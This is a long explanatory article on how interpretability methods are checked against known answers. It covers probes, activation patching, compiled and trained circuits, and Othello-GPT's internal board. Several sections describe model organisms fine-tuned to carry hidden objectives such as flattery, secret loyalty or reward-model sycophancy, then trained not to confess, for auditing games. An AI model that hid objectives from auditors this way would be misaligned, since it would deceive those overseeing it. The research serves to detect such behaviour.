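# Naturally trained networks whose internal plans and states can be checked from outside

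## Why interpretability methods need known answers

Interpretability is the study of what information a neural network holds while it works and how it turns an input into an output. The field exists because nobody writes the program that a trained network runs. Engineers set an objective, such as predicting the next word of a text or winning games of chess, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's numbers, often billions of them, until it performs well. Interpretability researchers then try to reconstruct parts of the resulting program. They often conclude that, on a given input and at a given point in the computation, the network was representing something specific, such as a bridge, a grammatical subject or the last word of a line of verse.

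Usually nothing outside an interpretability method can confirm its results. For example, some tools put a network's internal numbers into words by giving them to a second language model, which answers questions about them in English. The answers are often plausible, but the second model may only have reconstructed the original input and inferred the rest from that. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes this failure as severe and prevalent. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that reliance on intuition had already produced illusory progress, and called for hypotheses that an experiment could refute. The 2026 survey still lists as an open question whether explanations of a network's mechanisms have an objective ground truth at all.

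Ground truth here means an answer known independently of the interpretability method, against which the method's finding can be scored. Some tasks supply one. A board game has a true position after every move, a chess engine can work out the best continuation, and a finished couplet shows which word the second line ended on. Researchers can then make an external check: they compare what they read from the network with a fact about the game or the text. (The main alternative is to plant a known mechanism in a network and see whether a method finds it.)

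### Networks and the tools for reading them

Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the architecture behind current chatbots. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, the units into which its designers cut the input: pieces of words in a text, moves in a game record, squares on a chessboard. For each token the network keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. The computation passes through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things. Its attention heads bring in information from other tokens. Its multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the numbers at each token separately. Both add their results to what was already there:

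new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

Every component adds to the same stream, so researchers can ask what each one contributed. A network's activations are the numbers it computes on a particular input, in the stream or anywhere else.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen fact from a network's activations. They collect activations from many inputs, label each with the fact, such as whether a word is a noun or a square is empty, and fit the classifier. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the activations.

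A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network trained without labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then name each feature after the inputs that activate it most strongly. A transcoder applies the same idea to a step of computation, predicting an MLP's output from its input using a few active features. Barez and colleagues note that two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half their features, so the names need outside support.

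Other tools change the activations. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, explain activation patching with two prompts. The model answers "Paris" to "The capital of France is" and "Berlin" to "The capital of Germany is". The researcher stores the activations from the France prompt, then runs the Germany prompt again with one component's activations replaced by the stored ones. If the answer changes to "Paris", that component carried information that the answer depends on.

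In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to a network's activations, scaled up or down, and record how the output changes. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe how researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a feature in a Claude model that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature can influence the output, but not how much it does so at its ordinary strength.

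### Presence, use and procedure

A claim that a network "was thinking of X" can mean at least three things, and an invented chess position helps to distinguish them. White has a queen on c4, a knight on h6, a king on g1, and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on h8, pawns on g7 and h7, and a rook on d8. It is White's turn, and White can win by sacrificing the queen on g8, where it gives check. The knight guards that square, so the king cannot capture the queen and the rook must. The knight then moves to f7 and gives checkmate, since Black's rook and pawns block every escape. Suppose a chess network plays the queen to g8, and someone claims that it was thinking of the knight's later move.

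A test for presence checks whether the activations contain the later move. A researcher uses an engine to compute the best line of play (the principal variation) in thousands of other positions, then trains a probe on the activations to predict the square where the player's second move will land. On the position above, the probe should predict f7, and the researcher can check its prediction against the engine's line.

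The test of use is whether that information affects the move the network chooses. Adding a black bishop on g6 makes the sacrifice fail, because the bishop can capture the knight on f7. The researcher stores activations from this altered board and patches some of them into the run on the original board. If these activations carry information about the knight's follow-up, and the network depends on it, the probability of the queen move should fall. But it may also fall if the patched activations carry only the information that a bishop stands on g6. Patching in activations from boards where the bishop stands on a harmless square helps distinguish these explanations.

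A full account of the network's procedure for arriving at f7 would name the components that detect the forced capture, those that establish that the king has no escape, and those that link the knight to its square, and give the order in which they act. It would also show whether the network calculates the checkmate or recalls it. This checkmate is a textbook pattern, so a network that met it often enough in training could recognise the arrangement of pieces and play the queen to g8 without representing any later move.

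Known answers help more with some of the three questions than with others. Researchers can check the probe against the engine, and they can test use by intervening on the network and observing its output. But they have no known answer for the procedure, because the engine finds the same checkmate by its own search, which is no evidence of the steps inside the network. Procedures are hard to establish even in very small networks. Barez and colleagues cite the example of networks trained on group operations, a type of abstract algebra. One team published an explanation of the learned algorithm in 2023, another team called it incomplete in 2024 and offered a different one, and in 2025 a third analysis found both incomplete.

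### Why a successful probe does not show use

In an analogy from Millière and Buckner, someone throws block letters that spell a word into a pond. A sufficiently good instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word. Similarly, a network's activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

A probe might also work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the network, and this problem is acute for board games. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. A list of moves determines the position on the board, so any network that retains the list contains the board in the weak sense that someone who knows the rules, or a powerful probe,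 could work it out. To be interesting, a claim that the network contains the board has to mean that the network has already worked out the position, so that a simple probe can read it off.

Philosophers set even stricter standards for representation. Millière and Buckner give three conditions: the activations carry information about a thing, they influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and they can misrepresent the thing. Ordinary probing provides evidence only for the first. The third is a good reason to want external checks, since nobody can tell that an internal state is mistaken without knowing the truth from another source.

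### The standard safeguards

One safeguard is to run the whole analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using the standard statistics of the day, found apparently significant brain responses. In the paper's AI counterpart, a probe on a randomly initialised copy of BERT, an early transformer language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. The paper also collects evidence that sparse autoencoders and some causal methods yield plausible explanations of random networks. It proposes using the random network as the null hypothesis, so that a finding counts only if it is stronger than what the same analysis finds there. For probing, this test removed some false discoveries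 and made the remaining effects substantially smaller.

Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks to test the probe instead of the network. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging on ELMo, an older language network. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. No network could have learned these tags from text, so a probe that predicts them accurately has memorised them. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

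| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes score almost the same on the real task, but the more flexible one could learn nearly anything, so its success is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also correct a comparison with an untrained network. A linear probe reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained version, which suggests that training added almost nothing. But selectivity was 31.4 for the trained network and 20.6 for the untrained one, a sign that the probe on the trained network relied less on recognising individual words.

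Researchers still use the method, and they now design the control to test for the specific shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a given internal state will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting how far along the chain a state lies. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs. Its control probes did no better than guessing, while nearly all the real ones scored close to 100%.

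Control tasks can mislead, too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which by the usual reading made it the least selective of the probes compared. The paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. It attributes the conflict to the method's assumption that random labels guarantee that the activations hold nothing relevant to the control task. That assumption fails because each word has a fixed tag, so the tag depends on the word's identity, which activations normally encode.

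Interventions also need a baseline. A large enough push in almost any direction will disturb a network's output, so Barez and colleagues recommend comparing an intervention's effects with those of pushing in random directions and of removing randomly chosen components of matched size. It is better still to predict the effects beforehand. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment on whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses when it matches verbs to subjects. The experimenters altered activations to represent a word as inside such a clause when it was outside, or the reverse. Linguistic theory predicts which alteration should raise the error rate and which should lower it, and simply damaging the network would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

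The reverse inference, that a network doesn't need some information if its behaviour survives when researchers delete it, is weaker. The network may hold a second copy or have another route to the same output. *Refit the Probe* warns in its subtitle that removing a single direction is not a test of necessity.

### What "naturally trained" means

A naturally trained network learns from an ordinary objective, such as winning games or predicting the next token, without anyone specifying its inner workings. In other networks, somebody puts the mechanism there, for example by writing a program and compiling it into a transformer's weights. Naturally trained networks can be made for research or for use. Researchers trained Othello-GPT, which predicts moves in the board game Othello, and the network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban in order to study them. The chess program Leela and Anthropic's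 language model Claude 3.5 Haiku were made for use, but all four networks acquired their mechanisms through training. Beckmann and Queloz stress that a language model's training objective reveals little about how the model fulfils it, and that the features inside are not explicitly programmed.

The definition has borderline cases. Designers can favour one kind of solution through the architecture or training data without dictating it. Further training meant to make Claude a helpful assistant deliberately shaped its conduct, but nobody specified how it should find a rhyme. When researchers train a network for study, it is usually small, and they pick its task because they can compute the right answers. Its mechanism can be natural in the sense defined here and still be easier to interpret than anything in a commercial model.

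### Present states and future steps

In some cases, the network tracks the present state of something, and in others it plans a future step. In Othello, for example, the state to track is the board position, and the rules and the moves so far determine the one correct answer. Planning here means that the network represents a later move or word and that this representation affects what it does before that point. It need not involve a search through alternatives or anything like conscious intention.

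Plans are harder to check. The engine's best line, the moves the network later makes and the opponent's actual reply may all differ. When a probe's reading disagrees with the engine, either the probe has failed or the network has a bad plan, and we can't tell which from the engine alone. Future moves also depend heavily on the current position. In the invented position, the knight on h6 already attacks f7, a square from which it would check the cornered king. A probe could learn to identify such squares from the current arrangement of pieces alone, and it would often predict the move after next correctly even if the network hadn't looked ahead. Evidence of planning therefore has to include tests on positions that look alike but call for different continuations, and an intervention that changes the supposed plan while leaving the network's representation of the current board intact.

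## Networks with planted mechanisms, and how well they stand in for natural ones

Researchers can be surest of what a network computes when they put the computation there themselves. The three main ways to do this are to compile a program into a network's weights, to train a network until its parts behave like the parts of a program, and to teach an existing language model a hidden behaviour. Each method produces more realistic networks than the one before, but researchers know less about how those networks work.

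### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) presented Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into working transformers. The programs are written in RASP, a small language with two kinds of operation. Elementwise operations change the value at each token separately, as an MLP does. Select-aggregate operations pick a set of tokens for each position and average a value over them, as an attention head does.

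Their running example computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. The program marks each x with a 1 and everything else with a 0, then averages the marks up to the current position:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiler represents the program as a graph of operations and lists the values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are finite. It translates each operation into a ready-made MLP or attention head and assigns these to layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on. Then it reserves separate directions in the residual stream for each variable, stacks the layers and writes out the weights. The example needs only one MLP and one attention head, and its residual stream has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for the marks and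 one for the fraction.

The answers to all three questions of presence, use and procedure are known for a network like this, but it looks very little like a trained one. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most of its weights and activations are zero. Lindner and colleagues warn that an interpretability method might exploit such differences, and they treat success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement. A method that fails on them may still be good, since it might rely on something that only trained networks have.

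They also tried to make the compiled networks more realistic by compressing them. They trained one matrix to squeeze the residual stream into fewer dimensions, left every other weight alone, and penalised departures from the original outputs at each layer. The fraction program worked about as well with six dimensions as with 14. A program that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but the average cosine similarity between its layers' outputs and the original ones stayed around 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. The original network stored each number's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, whereas the compressed one seems to have stored it as a quantity along a single dimension. Training just one matrix had replaced part of the planted mechanism, so the program no longer described the network exactly.

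### Training a network to match a program

Gupta and colleagues also start from a program, but they train a new network to carry it out. They assign each step of the program to an attention head or an MLP, then train the network with interchange interventions, which amount to activation patching on the program and the network at once.

If the fraction program runs on the main input "x a c x" but uses the marks from a second input, "a a c x", its answer is 0, 0, 0, 1/4. Training makes the same swap in the network by replacing the output of the MLP assigned to the marks with the output it would have had on the second input. It then penalises any answer other than 0, 0, 0, 1/4. This pushes the MLP to carry the marks and later components to depend on them.

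The original form of this training never swaps the outputs of components that have no assigned step, so a network can pass every swap while those components still contribute to its answers. Gupta and colleagues found that this happened. Their strict version also swaps an unassigned component's output for its output on a different input, and penalises the network if this makes its answer wrong. A third penalty covers errors on runs without swaps. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks until all of them passed both kinds of swap every time on held-out inputs.

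For these networks, researchers know which component carries each variable and that the answer depends on it. They don't know how the component encodes or computes the variable, because training doesn't constrain what happens inside each head and MLP. What they do know is also less certain under interventions that the training didn't use. For example, an unassigned component can still add a constant to the residual stream, and zeroing the component's output removes that constant. In one of the 16 networks, half the unassigned components changed at least three quarters of the answers when the experimenters zeroed them one at a time. Many researchers consider zeroing unreliable in any network, but Gupta and colleagues concede that the planted circuits may not be entirely true.

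A circuit is the set of components and connections that together perform a task, and several algorithms search for circuits automatically. ACDC works backwards through the network, cutting each connection in turn and discarding those whose removal makes little difference. Subnetwork probing learns which components or connections it can mask. Edge attribution patching estimates the importance of all connections at once from the network's gradients, the quantities that training uses to adjust weights. A variant uses integrated gradients to average these estimates over several points.

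Gupta and colleagues ran all of the methods on the 16 networks. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a connection in the planted circuit above one outside it. The table shows how often ACDC's score on a randomly chosen network would be higher than another method's, with ties counted as half.

| Rival method | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 91% | 0.00006 |
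| Subnetwork probing, components | 74% | 0.0004 |
| Edge attribution patching, integrated gradients | 56% | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 54% | 0.03 |

An earlier evaluation, based mostly on circuits that researchers had mapped by hand, had found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good. Testing on known circuits therefore settled a comparison that natural circuits had left open, at least for small networks with a single task. But the planting may explain part of the result. The trained networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because training continued until they passed every swap, and small gradients handicap methods that depend on them but not ACDC, which doesn't use gradients.

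By some measures, these networks are close to natural ones. On the fraction task, Gupta and colleagues compared the distribution of weights in one layer with that of a network trained in the ordinary way, and found a divergence of 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the strictly trained one. The circuits look less similar. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, can complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name, and researchers had mapped a circuit for this by hand. Gupta and colleagues swapped the outputs of single components in GPT-2. Swapping a component inside the circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for one outside it, and some outside components mattered more than some inside ones. In the network they had trained to do the same task with a simplified circuit, swapping a typical circuit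 component changed the answer 99% of the time, and swapping the others almost never did. The comparison is rough because each step of the planted circuit occupies a whole layer, but it suggests that the natural circuit is more spread out, has spare routes to the same answer, or is incompletely mapped. A method that works only when a few components determine the answer would therefore fail on GPT-2 even though it passed a test on the planted network.

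### Hiding a behaviour for investigators to find

Nobody can compile a whole language model, so researchers who want a large one with a known behaviour fine-tune it, which means training a finished model further on data they have chosen. They call the result a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology, because they have deliberately given it a known behaviour. In an auditing game, investigators who don't know the behaviour have to find it.

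Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025. Their model had a hidden objective of getting high scores from its reward model, the automatic grader whose scores steer a language model's training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams working blind identified the objective using techniques that included sparse autoencoders, whose active features pointed to it. This is good evidence that the tools can help people find a hidden objective in a language model. It is weaker evidence that the investigators understood how the model pursued the objective, because the game had no known answer to check that against.

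Testing tools on a single model also can't show which ones work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. They trained half the models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which PRISM-4 had shown it. Many of the models then revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to.

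The investigator was another language model, which had ten guesses per run. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target model, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which has an auxiliary model write many openings for the target to continue. Tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models with the milder anti-confession training, but made almost no difference on models trained on demonstrations. Both groups had the same behaviours, so the tools' measured usefulness depended on how the researchers had planted those behaviours.

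In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) specified the behaviour more exactly by fine-tuning 720 models to follow random decision trees, for instance on whether to buy a car with certain attributes. Some of the models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to give false explanations, and some gave none. Where the explanations were truthful, questioning the model worked at least as well as any tool that looked inside it. An auditor can therefore do well in an auditing game through good questioning, even if the game was meant to test interpretability. The decision tree also leaves open how the model computes the answer it should give to each input. The model might check the attributes in a different order from the tree or store combinations of them.

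### Traces of the planting

Fine-tuning can leave signs that a natural behaviour might not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 model organisms. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and averaged the difference between their activations at the first five tokens. The text was unrelated to the planted behaviour, but the average difference revealed the subject of the training when they converted it into words or added it to the model's activations as it wrote. With the difference added, a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes produced recipes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. An investigating model with access to these results identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as one that could only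 chat with the model, and did over 30 times better on the details.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting, and that the model learned to favour one subject all the time because every training example was about it. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace, but sometimes the model then learned the intended behaviour less well.

Outright leakage is another sign. In June 2026, Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reported on 18,584 completions from document-trained AuditBench models, a smaller set based on Qwen 14B. The models weren't told to play PRISM-4, but 15.2% of the completions mentioned it or its fictitious maker. When asked what had inspired the author of a book, one model named the communication patterns of PRISM-4. In a comment on the post, another group reported a tool that looks for text to which the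 fine-tuned model assigns a much higher probability than a reference model does. An investigator using the tool had an average detection rate of 73% on AuditBench, higher than with any other tool tested there. The group considers this a problem, because a model that had become deceptive on its own wouldn't have such documents to leak.

### How much the recipe matters

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much results depend on the method of planting. They gave small models, of about a billion parameters, one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines when the conversation turns to the military. They planted each quirk by seven methods. Six fine-tuned a finished model on demonstrations, documents, or pairs of answers with one marked as preferred, with or without unrelated data. The seventh, meant to be more realistic,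 repeated the preference-training stage of a model's original development with some of the data altered to carry the quirk. This was possible for OLMo, one of the two base models, because its training data is public.

Earlier comparisons were confounded by differences in how often models showed their quirks, because a model that shows its quirk more often is easier to catch. Szablewski and colleagues tuned the training so that, with few exceptions, the versions of a given quirk showed it at nearly the same rate. They then applied four techniques: steering, activation oracles (models that answer questions about activations in English), and two "lenses" that translate a network's intermediate activations into the words they make more likely.

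The scores still differed widely between planting methods. The integrated models scored lowest or second lowest in every family under activation oracles and steering, but no other ranking was consistent across quirks, techniques and base models. Changing only the source of the training data for the submarine quirk altered the scores, even when the models showed the quirk at the same rate. Shuffling the data had little effect, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the differences. However, this check covered only the baking quirk, which was already hard to detect.

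The biggest drop came from distillation, in which a model without a quirk learns it from the ordinary answers of a model that has it. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% in their students. One explanation is that the students never saw the stylistically odd data that had left traces in their teachers. Mixing in unrelated data, the remedy Minder and colleagues proposed, was unreliable here. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find twice, easier twice, and about as hard four times.

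None of the study's 157 models acquired its quirk naturally. The integrated training changes one stage of development and only approximates how a quirk might arise in practice. The experiment shows that planted models differ greatly from one another, so a tool's score on one can't be assumed to hold for another. It also suggests that natural behaviours would be harder to read than most planted ones, but it doesn't measure how much harder, and nobody has repeated it with large models or dangerous behaviours.

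### Damage to the rest of the model

Planting a behaviour can also harm unrelated abilities. Arcadia Alignment found that almost all the organisms it tested had less coherent preferences than their base models, and that many followed instructions less well. One of AuditBench's developers replied that broken reasoning in the Qwen models probably came from a format chosen to train them without reasoning, and that the benchmark's main results used Llama. Another commenter argued that a model trained to be poetic should be expected to follow precise instructions less well.

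Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, made the complaint more systematic in October 2026. They propose three objectives for any organism:

- It should show the behaviour when the trigger is present, and not when it is absent.
- It should keep the general abilities of its base model, which they measure by tests of knowledge and of chat quality.
- Its outputs should look natural. A judge shouldn't be able to tell its written reasoning from the base model's, and its activations on unrelated text shouldn't reveal the training, as they did for Minder and colleagues.

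A review of 11 earlier projects found that all had measured the planted behaviour, but none had fully reported chat quality. The same study then tested two released collections, Pando and Lottery. A sample of 80 Pando models kept 85.7% of the base model's chat quality and scored 46.7% on a scale of natural reasoning, where 100% means indistinguishable from the base model. Retraining them on the same decision rules, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers, repaired much of the damage. In the Lottery collection, models trained on demonstrations mixed with chat data had lost chat quality and natural reasoning, while those trained on documents had telltale activations.

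The tools tended to work less well on the more damaged models. Among 19 *Lottery* models, the logit lens, the simpler of the two lenses, recovered more of the quirk from those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). In Pando, the same lens improved most on the models whose knowledge and chat quality improved most under retraining. Minder and colleagues, by contrast, showed that crude planting can make a behaviour too easy to find.

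On new models, the direction varied. Wang and colleagues planted three biases in a model that answers medical questions, including a tendency to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis and one to give Asian patients low doses, and audited 163 versions. The Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, detected more of the racial bias in models that had kept more medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less of the gender bias in models that had kept more of their chat quality (−0.40). The experiments don't show that the damage itself changed what the tools could find, but the correlations rule out a simple correction, such as assuming that every method will do somewhat worse on natural models.

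Wang and colleagues recommend training on preferences rather than demonstrations, and then moving the weights part of the way back:

new weights = (1 − q) × base weights + q × fine-tuned weights

In one model with an age bias, the bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as before, and it fell below the required level only at 0.6 or less. As q decreased, medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the base model's. They advise against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to, because it made the written reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. This conflicts with the earlier advice to mix in unrelated text, so anyone building a model organism has to choose which artefact to risk. They also acknowledge that their measures are proxies for realism, and that a developer could satisfy them without making a realistic model.

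### What a natural test case would have to supply

Better recipes for planting a mechanism can remove particular artefacts, but somebody still chooses the behaviour and adds it to the model. A natural test case would need a mechanism that formed together with the rest of the network, so there would be no earlier copy without it to compare against. This matters because Szablewski and colleagues got their strongest results from techniques that compare a model with a version lacking the planted behaviour, and developers often have no such version of a real model.

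It would also need an answer that changes from one input to the next, as the position in a board game does. A model with a secret loyalty has only one thing to discover, so a lucky guess can find it. If the answer changes, researchers can score a method thousands of times on the same network and see where it fails. The answer should be something the network doesn't state in its output at that moment, such as the square where a piece will land two moves later. Otherwise, asking the network would be enough, as it is with Pando's truthful models.

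There would still be no known answer for the procedure. Researchers would have to write down the steps they believe the network takes, then test them as Gupta and colleagues test theirs, by swapping values in both the written procedure and the network and comparing the outputs. Nobody would have trained the network to pass this test, and its computation may be as widely spread as it seems to be in GPT-2.

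## Othello-GPT: a board recovered from lists of moves

Othello-GPT comes close to meeting these requirements. It is a small transformer that learned to predict the next move in Othello, a two-player board game, from lists of earlier moves, without being shown a board or told the rules. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, found that its activations nevertheless encode the position of the discs, and that editing the activations to change this position changes the moves the network predicts.

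### The game and the training task

Othello uses an 8 × 8 board and discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with two black and two white discs on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. Each player in turn must place a disc on an empty square so that it and another disc of the same colour enclose an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs. The player then turns over the enclosed discs. A player with no legal move passes. One move can turn over discs several squares away, and a disc may change colour many times in a game.

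Li and colleagues wrote each game as a list of squares, with one token for each of the 60 squares where players can place a disc. The tokens did not encode the squares' positions on the board, so the network had to learn from the games alone that B4 is next to C4. The network has eight layers with eight attention heads each, a residual stream of 512 numbers, and about 25 million parameters in total. They trained it on 20 million games in which a program chose every move at random from the legal ones. For these games, the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability.

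On new games, the network's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. For a second version, trained on about 110,000 human championship games, the rate was 5.17%. This measure is lenient because it counts only the top-ranked move. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability that Othello-GPT gives to all illegal moves and found that the total rises during the game, reaching 7.1% by move 58.

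The network can't have produced this result by memorising games. Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. Its predictions were still illegal only 0.02% of the time on games it could not have seen. Some boards from those games also arise from other openings, but the network receives only the moves.

Replaying a list of moves gives the true state of all 64 squares, so anyone can check a probe's reading of the board square by square. The rules also help test whether the network uses its internal board, because they determine which moves are legal on any board, including one that a researcher has altered. The network outputs only a next move, so nobody can read the board directly from its output.

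### Reading the board with probes

Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square to predict from the activations whether the square was empty, black or white. They tried linear probes and slightly more flexible ones with one hidden layer, each on the two trained networks and on an untrained copy. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
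|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| One hidden layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did little better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The non-linear probes recovered the board almost perfectly from the network trained on random games. They were less accurate on the championship network, which was trained on fewer than a hundredth as many games.

A flexible probe might work out the board itself instead of reading it from the network. Testing the probes on an untrained network partly addresses this worry. The untrained network's activations also preserve some information about the moves, yet the non-linear probe hardly beat the linear one there, which suggests that its advantage on the trained network comes from something the network learned. However, an untrained network may also scramble the moves in a way that makes them harder for a probe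 to use, so editing the board represented in the trained network's activations provides stronger evidence.

### Flipping one disc inside the network

An example worked out from the rules shows what a successful edit has to achieve. Letters label the rows from the top, and numbers label the columns. Suppose that Black opens with C5. This encloses the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. The middle of the board then looks like this, with White to move:

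| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | | | | |
| **C** | | | black | |
| **D** | | black | black | |
| **E** | | white | black | |

White has three legal moves: C4, C6 and E6. Each encloses one black disc between the new disc and the white one on E4. If a researcher edits the activations to represent E5 as white, E6 becomes illegal on that board, because no black disc remains between it and E4. Two other moves become legal, because E5 can now be the far end of a line: B5 encloses the discs on C5 and D5, and C3 encloses the one on D4. C4 and C6 stay legal. A network that uses its internal board should therefore drop one move, add two and keep two. Random damage to the activations would be unlikely to do exactly that.

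To score an edit, Li and colleagues took as many of the network's top-ranked moves as there were legal moves on the altered board, then added the number of illegal moves among them to the number of legal moves left out. If the edit in the example had no effect, the network's top four moves would be C4, C6, E6 and some other square. That would usually give four errors, two for illegal moves and two for omitting B5 and C3.

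They used the non-linear probe to make their edits. They adjusted the activations at the latest move in small steps until the probe's output matched the altered board, then let the network compute its next layer and made the adjustment again. They had to repeat the edit because later layers also draw on information that it had not changed. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour. Editing every layer from the fourth onwards worked best.

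On 1,000 boards from legal play, these edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. Li and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The altered board in the example is also unreachable. It has five discs, so Black must have made exactly one move, but every possible first move leaves White with a single disc. The network can't have learned which moves usually follow an impossible position, so it must be combining information about separate squares rather than looking up whole boards in an internal table. This doesn't quite show that it has learned the rules in general, because an impossible board may still consist of ordinary lines of discs.

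### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Because the linear probes performed poorly, the network seemed to store the board in a complicated, non-linear form. This would have been a problem for interpretability, since steering and sparse autoencoders both assume that networks represent features as directions in their activations. Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field, had predicted that the network had an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation was truly non-linear.

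In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes how a single neuron's behaviour revealed that the network records whose disc is on a square instead of its colour. On odd-numbered moves, the neuron responded when D1 was white and E2 was black. On even-numbered moves, it responded when D1 was black and E2 was white. Black usually moves on odd turns and White on even ones, so in both cases D1 belonged to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move. Recording the board this way makes sense because the network predicts moves for both players, and both follow the same rules.

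A little algebra shows why this defeats a linear probe for colour. Let *ownership* be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let *turn* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Then, with +1 standing for black and −1 for white:

colour = ownership × turn

A linear probe can only add up weighted quantities, so it can't multiply these two. Ownership alone doesn't give the colour either, because the value for a disc that stays black switches between +1 and −1 with every move. The probe can still detect whether a square is empty. About half the squares are empty on average over a game, so a probe that identified every empty square and got half the disc colours right would be about 75% accurate, which is close to what the linear probes achieved. A probe with a hidden layer can perform the multiplication, and Nanda suspects that this is what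 the successful probes did.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the idea systematically on the network that Li and colleagues had released. They trained new probes with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". These are the best accuracies at any layer:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
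| One hidden layer | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at that stage of the game gives 61.8%, but this is an undemanding baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares the probes with a predictor that knows which player placed each disc but never turns any discs over. It gets 80% of the squares right. The linear probe for black and white scored only 74% in this comparison, so its accuracy is no evidence at all that the network keeps track of flips. With the new labels, the same kind of predictor reached 81% and the linear probe 99%. Garg expresses the result as the share of the remaining distance that the probe covers:

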